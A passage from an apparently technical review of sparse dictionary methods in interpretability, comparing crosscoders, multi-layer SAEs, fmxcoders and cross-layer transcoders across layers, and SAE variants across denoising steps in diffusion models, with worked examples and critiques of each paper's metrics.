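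A fixed decoder can still identify a feature after the feature's effect on the model's next step has almost disappeared. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, a model starts from one entity in a knowledge graph and follows a chain of relations to others. In one of their two designs, the correct next entity scored 0.650 when the model had just computed the current one. After the same state had gone through further passes, the logit lens still identified the current entity 96.9% of the time, but the next entity's score was only 0.038. Adding a single direction, the average difference between newly computed and later states, raised that score to 0.698.

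In the other design, a similar direction separates relations the model has not yet used from those it has. Liang and colleagues estimated it at positions 5 to 11 of the chain, within the training range, and applied it at position 14, beyond that range. Replacing an unused relation's state with its used version reduced accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. But the difference between unused and used states shrank further along the chain. Its component along the direction measured at the trained positions was about 28 up to position 15, 16.1 at position 21 and 9.1 at position 23.

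## Shared dictionaries across layers

When a latent in one layer's SAE has no match at the next layer, the network may have changed, or the two SAEs may have divided the same concepts differently. A crosscoder avoids this ambiguity by learning one dictionary for all layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design.

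### How a crosscoder works

Take one token, and let $h_\ell$ be its activation at layer $\ell$. A crosscoder gives each latent $i$ a separate encoder vector $e_{i,\ell}$ for every layer and adds up what these vectors detect:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell e_{i,\ell}\cdot h_\ell + b_i\right).$$

This gives each latent a single strength for the token, which applies to all layers. Each latent also has a separate decoder direction $d_{i,\ell}$ for every layer. The crosscoder uses the same strengths to rebuild the activation at each one:

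$$\hat h_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,\ell}.$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \left\|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \left\|d_{i,\ell}\right\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. A latent with strength 1 and decoder directions of length 1 at four layers adds 4 to the penalty (before the factor $\lambda$), the same as four separate single-layer latents. If the penalty instead treated the four directions as one long vector, the latent would add only $\sqrt4 = 2$, so spreading a latent over several layers would add less to the loss. Lindsey and colleagues summed the lengths, which is better for finding layer-specific latents and makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

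These equations allow any angle between a latent's directions at layers 10 and 20. The two directions belong to one latent only because the same strength $f_i$ multiplies both. A crosscoder therefore defines a feature by joint activity. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, in which a feature had to keep its direction to count as the same. In the earlier example of a rotated concept, a crosscoder could use one latent before and after the rotation, even though the old probe no longer works well.

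A crosscoder can also merge different features that are active together. Suppose early layers detect the word "Paris" and later layers retrieve the fact that Paris is a capital. If the two always occur together in the training text, one latent can cover both, and they will look like one feature whose direction changes between layers. The crosscoder can also split one concept across several latents, because each latent has a fixed ratio of strengths between layers. If later layers amplify a concept in legal documents but not elsewhere, the crosscoder needs a second latent to account for the difference.

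### How far the directions turn

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure that separate SAEs learn repeatedly. But the crosscoder was less efficient to train than the SAEs, and in large training runs it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

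The length of a latent's decoder direction at each layer indicates how much the latent contributes there. In a random sample of 50 latents, most peaked at one layer and faded on either side, sometimes abruptly but more often gradually. There was no typical span, and many latents contributed substantially across most or all of the model. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18.

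Most latents' directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. These results, from a method that needs no labelled examples, broadly agree with Henry's finding that difference-in-means directions change a lot across layers. But Lindsey and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and give no average cosine to compare with Henry's.

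Another of their experiments suggests where the drift comes from. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, only in the MLP's output, or in both. Latents found in both had a direction in each place, and the two directions were only weakly aligned on average. The MLP seems to write many of the stream's features back along new directions. Its output is added to the stream, so if a feature is $(1,0)$ before the MLP and the MLP writes it as $(0,1)$, the sum is $(1,1)$, which is 45 degrees from the original direction.

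A shared dictionary may also describe some layers much better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained a crosscoder on 17 points in a small model that writes children's stories, then replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones. On a scale where 1 means no harm to the model's predictions and 0 means as much harm as deleting the layer's MLP output, the reconstructions averaged above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. This crosscoder had only 1,536 latents, twice the width of the model's residual stream, so a larger one might do better. Still, a latent's direction at a poorly reconstructed layer is weak evidence of what the network represents there.

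### One direction for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained a single ordinary SAE on residual stream activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent has the same decoder direction at all layers, but it can activate more strongly at some layers than others. If the network represents a concept along the same direction throughout, the corresponding latent should become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

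Lawson and colleagues expected latents to be active at several layers on a single token, but most were active at only one. Over many tokens, the same latents were active at many different layers. The researchers treated each latent's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. The variance is 0 on each token, but 9 when the two are pooled. In the models they tested, the average latent's pooled variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. The average variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the pooled variance.

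This pattern could arise because the network soon moves each concept to a different direction, or because of how the SAE selects latents. This SAE rescales the activations and keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer. If later layers add a lot to the residual stream, an unchanged concept makes up a smaller share of the total and can drop out of the top 32, even though a probe could still detect it.

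If the layers differ only in the coordinates they use, translating them into common coordinates should make latents stay active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tried this with tuned-lens maps fitted by Belrose and colleagues. Latents spread over more layers on single tokens relative to their pooled spread, but the pooled spread shrank to about 37% to 41% of the total, and the overall pattern was similar. The tuned lens learns to predict the next token, so it may not align concepts that have little effect on that prediction.

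An SAE with one direction per latent might also learn several latents for a concept whose direction changes across layers. Lawson and colleagues checked for such duplicates by comparing all pairs of decoder directions. The cosines were only slightly higher than those between random vectors, whereas a control made of noisy copies had a second peak in its cosines around 0.5, so close copies are probably uncommon. Henry's results suggest that copies would have a cosine of about 0.3, and such copies could still account for some of the slight excess.

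Some of the results depend on how one measures spread across layers. As the dictionary grew, the pooled variance rose as a share of the total, but the number of layers at which a latent was regularly active fell. This can happen because variance increases with the distance between active layers, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

Lawson and colleagues first tried a design like the crosscoder but abandoned it, mainly because each latent has one activation per token, shared by all layers, so they could not plot how its activity changes from layer to layer. The lengths of a crosscoder's decoder vectors do vary by layer, but they are the same for every token. A crosscoder can therefore follow a concept whose direction changes across layers, but it cannot show at which layer the concept appears on a particular token. A multi-layer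 SAE can show this, but only while the concept's direction stays roughly the same.

### Decoder lengths and layer deletion

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find cross-layer features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models and measured each latent's spread in two ways.

Norm coherence uses the decoder directions. It divides the sum of their lengths by the largest one:

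$$c^{\mathrm n}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_{i,\ell}\|}{\max_\ell \|d_{i,\ell}\|}.$$

With eight layers, this ranges from 1 (all the length at one layer) to 8 (equal lengths everywhere). Functional coherence uses the encoder instead. It sets one layer's input to zero, leaves the other seven unchanged, and measures the average relative change in the latent's strength, $S_{i,\ell}$. Then it combines the eight results in the same way:

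$$c^{\mathrm f}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}}.$$

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 at one layer and 0.9 at each of the other seven. Its norm coherence is $(1 + 7\times0.9)/1 = 7.3$. Suppose also that its strength is 10, with 5 coming from one layer, 3 from a second and 2 from the other six together. Deleting one layer's input at a time lowers the strength by 50% for the largest contributor, 30% for the second largest and a total of 20% across the other six. Functional coherence is then $100\%/50\% = 2$.

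These scores are close to the measured averages. In Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder had a norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that the average latent takes its information from just two layers, but a latent would also score 2 if half its strength came from one layer and the other half came equally from the remaining seven. The sparsity step can also inflate the score. If a latent barely passes the cutoff, deleting any layer could switch it off and give it a perfect score of 8.

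Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. First, each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights, and nothing makes a latent represent the same concept at different layers. Second, the loss does not discourage a latent from relying on a single layer.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, addresses the first problem by factorizing the weights. All the encoder weights form a three-dimensional block, or tensor, in which $E_{j,i,\ell}$ is the weight on coordinate $j$ for latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. A standard crosscoder learns every entry independently. An fmxcoder computes each entry from three smaller matrices:

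$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(P_j\,Q_i\,R_\ell).$$

$P_j$ is the matrix for coordinate $j$, $Q_i$ for latent $i$ and $R_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has its own factorization. All latents share $R_\ell$, so changing it affects every latent at that layer. For Gemma 2 2B, all the differences between layers in the encoder vectors of 16,384 latents come from the eight layer matrices, which together contain $32\times12\times8 = 3{,}072$ numbers. The total number of parameters is about the same as in a standard crosscoder because the other matrices are large.

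Demou and colleagues address the second problem with layer masking. During training, they set each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, independently for every token, and still require the fmxcoder to reconstruct all eight layers. With $p = 0.05$, at least one layer is missing for $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$ of tokens. A latent that reads only from the missing layer disappears, which makes the reconstruction worse.

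The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error and the probing score. To get the probing score, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes in each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a language or the topic of a news story. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Measure | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
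|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both fmxcoders beat the standard crosscoder on both measures in all four models, with one training run for each combination of model and method. With 5% masking, functional coherence roughly doubled, to about 4 in Pythia-410M. Factorization without masking and masking a standard crosscoder both left it at about 2.

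Latents with high functional coherence often responded to meaningful groups of words. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for negative emotions scored 7.0, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. Demou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the latents into semantic concepts and surface patterns. It classified between 128 and 405 latents as semantic in the standard crosscoders, compared with between 1,195 and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoders.

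### Does masking find cross-layer features or reward them?

Functional coherence measures where the crosscoder gets its information, which may differ from where the network represents the concept. Suppose the network represents a concept in all eight layers, always on the same tokens. A crosscoder latent could detect it at one layer and correctly reconstruct it at all eight. The latent would have a functional coherence of 1, even though it describes a true cross-layer feature. Digits may be an example, since one layer could be enough to recognise a digit that the network represents in many. A score of about 2 is therefore weak evidence that standard crosscoders miss cross-layer features. Their low probing scores on the three larger models are a better reason for concern.

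Masking directly rewards reading from several layers. Functional coherence is also measured by deleting one layer's input, and the masked fmxcoder was trained with such deletions while the standard crosscoder was not. A higher score after masking is therefore partly a sign that training worked as designed. Masking made no difference without factorization, so the reward is not always effective, but this may only mean that a standard crosscoder has trouble learning to spread its latents over more layers.

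Probing is a more independent test because the masking objective does not use its labels. In all four models, the unmasked fmxcoder had the highest probing F1, and masking lowered it by about 5 to 9 points. In a broader set of trials on Pythia-410M, more masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. The increase in semantic latents can't be attributed specifically to masking, because Demou and colleagues compared the masked fmxcoder with the standard crosscoder and gave no count for the unmasked fmxcoder. Factorization clearly produces a better dictionary by these measures, but it is not yet known whether masking finds more of the network's own cross-layer features.

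Researchers would learn more by removing a latent's direction from the network's residual stream at one layer, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the concept disappears from them. Zeroing an input to the crosscoder cannot show this because it leaves the network's other activations unchanged.

### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders for studying how one feature produces another, because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, while a crosscoder reconstructs activations. Palit and colleagues traced probe scores with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can also write to the outputs of later MLPs.

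In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to graph how latents influence one another and the output. One cross-layer latent can replace a chain of similar latents at successive layers, which simplifies the graphs. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

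Such shortcuts are accurate if the layers in between only preserve or amplify the feature. If one of those layers uses the feature to compute something new, the transcoder may skip a real step. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Ameisen and colleagues used

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\left(s\,\|D_i\|\,f_i\right),$$

where $D_i$ joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and $s$ is a constant. Writing to four layers with vectors of length 1 gives $\|D_i\| = 2$, while four separate latents would have a total length of 4. The $\tanh$ function also levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, writing to more layers costs almost nothing.

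A small network with three yes-or-no inputs, $A$, $B$ and $C$, shows how this can hide a step. Its first MLP writes $P$ if $A$ and $B$ are both present, and its second writes $R$ if $P$ and $C$ are both present. A transcoder that follows these steps has a first-layer latent for "$A$ and $B$", which writes $P$, and a second-layer latent for "$P$ and $C$", which writes $R$.

Another transcoder, the shortcut, can produce the same outputs with two first-layer latents. One detects "$A$ and $B$ and $C$" and writes $P$ to the first MLP's output and $R$ to the second's. The other detects "$A$ and $B$ but not $C$" and writes only $P$. When all three inputs are present, the faithful version has two active latents and the shortcut has one. With $s = 1$ and all vectors and strengths equal to 1, the penalties (before the factor $\lambda$) are $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ for the faithful version and $\tanh(\sqrt2)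 \approx 0.89$ for the shortcut. On every other input the penalties are equal. Training would therefore favor the shortcut, in which $P$ plays no part in producing $R$. Summing the decoder lengths, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, would raise the shortcut's penalty only to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. If the lengths were summed and $\tanh$ were also removed, the two penalties would be equal.

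Ameisen and colleagues report a possible case in a real model. They gave it the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With separate transcoders for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with latents at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, their cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it. The separate transcoders are also approximations, so the interaction could be an artefact of using them.

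Ameisen and colleagues hoped to limit such problems by training the transcoder to match every MLP's output, not just the model's final output. This is not sufficient, because the shortcut in the small network matches both MLPs perfectly. A better safeguard is that shortcuts can require many latents. Suppose 50 clues can point to Denmark, and the model can combine "Denmark" with any of 20 questions to produce an answer. A transcoder that includes "Denmark" as a middle step needs about 70 latents, while one that skips it needs a separate latent for each of the 1,000 combinations. Skipping a step is therefore most likely when the step has few uses or the dictionary is very large.

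Interventions can detect some skipped steps. In the small network, removing $P$ between the two MLPs also removes $R$, but the shortcut predicts that $R$ will stay. Ameisen and colleagues compared the transcoder's predictions with the effects of changes in the real model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries seemed to give slightly less faithful predictions, possibly because they left more room for shortcuts. The predicted influence between pairs of latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. That test covers only latents the transcoder has learned, so it cannot directly reveal a missing middle step.

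Matching the model's output is an even weaker test. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with either cross-layer or separate transcoders and found very similar classification performance. Two transcoders can therefore replace the MLPs about equally well while representing the intermediate steps differently.

Latents that write mainly to later layers are common. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured what share of each latent's squared decoder length went to layers after the one it reads from, using two public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The share was generally above 80% for latents that did not resemble any single MLP neuron, and about 50% for a distinct group of neuron-like latents in the later layers. We cannot tell from these shares whether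 a latent represents a feature that persists across layers or a shortcut past intermediate steps.

It is also unclear how many of these latents correspond to stable parts of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeatedly trained single-layer transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, about 94% of the neuron-like latents had a close match in another training run, compared with about 9% of the rest. If the same is true of cross-layer transcoders, most of the latents that write mainly to later layers would not reappear in another training run.

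## Shared dictionaries across denoising steps and tokens

A diffusion model applies the same weights at every denoising step, so one dictionary can cover a layer's activations from a whole run, much as a crosscoder covers several layers. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses the simplest method, training an ordinary SAE on activations from all the steps together. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) also gives its SAE the timestep. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSAE, which learns from whole sequences of activations. The dictionary in *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) covers four parts of the network as well as every step.

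The designs differ in what a latent keeps from one step to the next:

| Dictionary | A latent's strength | A latent's decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja) | Separate at every step | Same at every step |
| TIDE (Huang and colleagues) | Separate at every step, with a detector that depends on the timestep | Same at every step |
| ReSAE (Yeung and colleagues) | One for the whole run | Can differ at every step |
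| SharedSAE (Lei and Yao) | Separate at every step and in every block, with a detector that depends on both | Same everywhere, apart from its length |

The trade-off is the same as between multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders. A latent with a fixed direction cannot represent a concept whose direction changes across steps, while giving a latent a single strength for all steps hides when the concept appears in a particular run. If a concept appears early in the generation of one image and late in another, ReSAE needs two latents.

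### One SAE for all the steps

Cywiński and Deja trained two SAEs on different blocks of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one to remove objects from the model and one to remove artistic styles. Each SAE had 20,480 latents, of which about 32 were active at each position in the image. The SAEs did not receive the timestep, so each latent had the same detector and the same direction at every denoising step. The two SAEs left 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained.

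To find the latents for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja compared each latent's share of the total activity on images with and without the concept:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t,c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,\neg c)}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ at timestep $t$. They computed the score and selected latents separately at each timestep. For styles, the cutoff left only one latent per timestep. During generation, they multiplied the selected latents by a negative number. A classifier then failed to recognise the removed style in 96.8% of images, and still recognised the other styles in 98.7%. For objects, the figures were 84.2% and 90.1%.

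These results show that a pooled dictionary is useful at every step. They are weaker evidence that any one latent represents a style throughout, because different latents can be selected at different steps.

Cywiński and Deja also tested how well the latents identified the object in the picture at each timestep. They used the part of the computation that does not receive the prompt, so the latents could not get the object's name from it. Accuracy with all latents rose as the picture took shape. An average of 1.9 selected latents per object was enough for high accuracy at most timesteps. More latents had high scores at early timesteps than at late ones. The network may spread a concept over more directions while the image is still noisy, or the SAE may divide noisy activations among more latents.

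### Giving the dictionary the timestep

Activations have a different distribution when the image is mostly noise, and a fixed detector has to work on all of them. TIDE first rescales and shifts each coordinate by amounts that depend on the timestep:

$$x_{\mathrm{mod}} = x \odot (1 + s_t) + b_t.$$

For a latent with encoder vector $e$, this gives

$$e^\top x_{\mathrm{mod}} = \left(e \odot (1+s_t)\right)^\top x + e^\top b_t.$$

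The scale turns the detector's direction and the shift moves its threshold, the same two changes as in the earlier two-class example. The latent's decoder direction does not change, so TIDE allows a concept to look different at different steps as long as one direction can still reconstruct it.

Huang and colleagues trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, a transformer-based diffusion model. On average, adding the timestep lowered the squared error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. When they trained on a random sixteenth of the image positions, adding the timestep raised the cosine only from 0.962 to 0.964. An SAE without the timestep was therefore nearly as good in this model, at least at recovering the activation's direction.

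The timestep matters more in some other cases. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that needs only four denoising steps and at first processes text and image tokens in two separate streams. These transcoders rescale and shift their inputs in the same way as TIDE. Without this adjustment, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. The text activations change between steps even though the prompt stays the same, because the network rescales them according to the timestep and attention mixes in information from the image.

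TIDE's training loss also contains the term $\|F_t - F_{t+1}\|^2$, which penalises change between neighbouring steps. The paper does not define $F$ there, but later uses it for the latents. If $F$ also means the latents here, training directly encourages them to stay the same, so their persistence is weaker evidence about the network. Huang and colleagues still saw the latents change abruptly at the timestep when the picture's outlines formed.

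### The same latent with different causes

A latent can persist across denoising steps while the network computes it differently. Mazur and colleagues chose 20 latents in FLUX's image stream and traced what activated them at each of the four steps. The text stream accounted for 89.9% of the attribution at the first step but only 5.4% at the last, with the rest coming from the image stream. All 20 latents shifted in the same direction.

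In this sense the network does go from "there should be a cat here" to "this is a cat", even if one latent covers both. An intervention supports this. Suppressing the text-stream latents for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never did, evidently because the image itself already carried the information.

The same shift occurred in a related model, FLUX.1[dev], where the image stream's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose from 8.5% to only 63.9%. The tracing is incomplete because earlier latents accounted for only 46% of what activated an image-stream latent, and much of the rest came from the transcoders' errors. Mazur and colleagues also note that the image's share is bound to be low at the first step, when the image is pure noise.

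### How ReSAE works

ReSAE removes whatever can be predicted from the previous step before extracting features. Yeung and colleagues applied it to a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran the model for 50 steps and recorded the layer's output at six of them, about ten steps apart. The layer works on an 8-by-8 grid and outputs 1,280 numbers at each position, so each position in an image gives a trajectory of six vectors. They collected 3.2 million trajectories from 50,000 images.

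The obvious approach is to join the six vectors into one long vector and train an SAE on it. This amounts to a crosscoder over time, in which each latent has one strength and six directions. But activations at neighbouring timesteps are very similar. After normalising each timestep, Yeung and colleagues found that copying the previous vector explained 57% of the variance at the five later timesteps, and a fitted linear map explained 67%.

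At each step the layer computes its output afresh from the prompt and the current noisy image, and the network stores none of these activations between steps. The similarity therefore means that the network repeatedly computes similar results. If the whole representation rotated between timesteps, copying the activations would predict poorly and a fitted map would predict well. Copying is nearly as good as the map, so most of what is linearly predictable seems to keep the same coordinates. But this is an average over whole activations, and the directions of individual concepts could still rotate.

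ReSAE fits a separate map for each transition and each position on the grid. With $a_i$ for the normalised activation at timestep $i$, the residual is

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The SAE then learns from the first activation and the five residuals, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$. It has 3,840 latents, of which 50 are active on an average trajectory. Each latent's decoder vector has six parts, $[u_0, u_1, \dots, u_5]$, and the maps convert these back into directions for the original activations:

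$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

A latent can act at a single transition and still describe a lasting feature. If only $u_3$ is nonzero, for example, the latent contributes nothing at the first three timesteps, appears at the fourth, and continues for as long as the maps carry it forward.

### Why the training objective affects persistence

A simple case shows what the subtraction changes. Let each activation be a single number, and let every map just copy the previous value. The table shows the squared error from leaving out three kinds of content:

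| Content left out | Raw values | Raw error | Residual values | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Appears at the fourth timestep and stays | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Present at the third timestep only | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2 |

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so it learns the content that most reduces its reconstruction error. When it trains on raw activations, content that lasts for six timesteps counts six times as much as content that lasts for one. When it trains on residuals, lasting longer makes no difference, and brief content counts for more. An SAE trained on raw activations will therefore contain more persistent features than one trained on residuals, even though both describe the same network.

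Yeung and colleagues prove a general version of this. The subtraction is an invertible linear map $L$ (plus constants), so it loses no information. Training on residuals is the same as training on raw activations with the squared error $\|e\|^2$ replaced by

$$e^\top L^\top \Sigma^{-2} L\, e,$$

where $\Sigma$ rescales the residuals to a similar size. The two SAEs differ only in which errors they avoid.

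The SAE trained on raw trajectories explained more of the variance in the raw activations than ReSAE did (0.58 against 0.47), while ReSAE explained more of the variance in the residuals (0.31 against 0.18). To see when each latent acts, Yeung and colleagues measured how much its directions changed at each transition beyond what the maps predict. In ReSAE, 64% of latents had at least three fifths of their total squared change at a single transition, compared with 4% in the raw SAE. The change peaked at one of the last two transitions for 21% of ReSAE latents, compared with 3% of raw SAE latents.

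The contrast between 64% and 4% is partly due to measuring with ReSAE's own maps. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between successive directions instead, the figures were 59% and 37%. ReSAE's latents are still more concentrated, but many latents in the raw SAE also change mainly at one transition.

### Switching the prompt partway through

To test the dictionaries against a known answer, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four switching points, giving 1,160 examples. For each example, they compared the latents' strengths with those from a run that kept the original prompt, and averaged the differences over the edited object. They then used a linear classifier to predict the switching point from these differences, a task where chance accuracy is 0.25.

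| Dictionary | Accuracy, all latents | Accuracy, five most informative latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One SAE on raw trajectories | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| One SAE on pooled timesteps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Separate SAEs for each timestep, on residuals | 0.63 | 0.42 |

An early switch changes the image more than a late one, so a classifier could succeed from the size of the difference alone. When all differences were rescaled to the same length, accuracy rose to 0.54 with ReSAE and fell to 0.27 with the raw SAE. The timing of the switch therefore affects which ReSAE latents change. The same classifier reached 0.60 on the activations, so most of the available information about timing remains in ReSAE's latents.

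The separate SAEs did best because each of their latents belongs to one timestep. If a latent for the fourth timestep changes and those for the first three do not, the change clearly began at the fourth. But the latents are not linked across timesteps, so following a feature would require matching them, which introduces errors. Good accuracy on this test therefore does not show that a dictionary can follow a feature over time. ReSAE's advantage is that it does reasonably well on the test while giving each latent a direction at every timestep.

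Several results make that advantage less certain. With 15,360 latents instead of 3,840, ReSAE's lead over the raw SAE shrank (0.35 against 0.33) and could be chance, although it remained clear when the classifier used only five latents. Yeung and colleagues also read the time of the switch directly from the five latents that changed most, without a classifier. This was right in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the raw SAE, but the version they had planned in advance was right in only 36%. Five latents also gave almost no information about the kind of edit (an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance). Yeung and colleagues trained each SAE once, on one layer.

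On a diffusion transformer, ReSAE also did better than a TIDE-style SAE at identifying which of three steps had a change of image class. ReSAE was right 62% of the time with five latents and 80% with all of them, compared with 54% and 51% for the TIDE-style SAE.

### One dictionary for blocks and steps

Lei and Yao covered the network's depth as well. They used SDXL 1.0, whose denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Their four attention blocks are one from the shrinking half, one from the middle and two from the enlarging half. Leaving out constant terms, a latent's strength before selection is an entry of

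$$u = E\,A_b(x/\sigma_b) + \phi(t) + \phi'(b,t).$$

Here $x$ is what block $b$ adds to its input, and $\sigma_b$ evens out the sizes of the blocks' outputs. $A_b$ is a small learned correction for each block, $E$ is the shared encoder, and the last two terms raise or lower each latent depending on the timestep and block. Only the 20 strongest of the 10,240 latents stay active.

Another term in the training loss pulls the blocks' latents together:

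$$\frac13\sum_{b\neq \mathrm{mid}}\left\|\bar z_b - \bar z_{\mathrm{mid}}\right\|^2.$$

It compares the average code $\bar z_b$ of each block with that of the middle block. A latent that responds to horses in one block and cars in another could satisfy it, as long as its average strength was the same in both. A crosscoder is stricter because each latent must have the same strength across all layers on every input. A U-Net also has no single residual stream through all its blocks, so there is less reason to expect one direction to mean the same thing in all four.

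Concepts kept some of their latents during denoising and lost others. Lei and Yao compared each concept's five most representative latents at each step with its five at the first step. In the block from the shrinking half, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485, or from about 3.7 latents out of five to 2.4 if overlap means the fraction shared. Overlap also fell in the other three blocks. The shrinking-half block remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share of activity generally declined while those of the middle block and one of the later blocks grew. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, leading latents in the early block faded as others in the later block became active.

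Some of this turnover may come from the dictionary. The term $\phi(t)$ changes the ranking of latents with the timestep, and since only 20 can be active, a small change in ranking can replace one latent with another. The choice of latents is also sensitive to noise. When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with the same prompts but different random seeds, the two sets of ten latents had an overlap of 0.525 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). That test differs from the one over time, but it suggests that an overlap of 0.485 does not require a large change in the network. When the time window moved, the selection was almost as stable without the timestep terms (0.720) as with them (0.735).

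Lei and Yao compared SharedSAE with four separate SAEs, but on different activations. SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, against 49.2% for the separate SAEs, and had about a quarter of the parameters. The separate SAEs came from earlier work on SDXL-Turbo, a version of the model that produces an image in one step, and Lei and Yao ran them in that setting. The difference between the two figures therefore cannot show that sharing a dictionary across blocks and steps improves the dictionary.

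On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, using SharedSAE to remove it cut the number of images that a detector flagged from 59 to 1. This experiment doesn't test whether a latent means the same thing in every block either, because Lei and Yao selected ten latents separately for each block.

### Dictionaries for text diffusion models

Some language models also generate by denoising. They start with a sequence of blank "mask" tokens, predict all of them at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat. Every position can attend to every other, so a word's activation can keep changing after the model has chosen the word.

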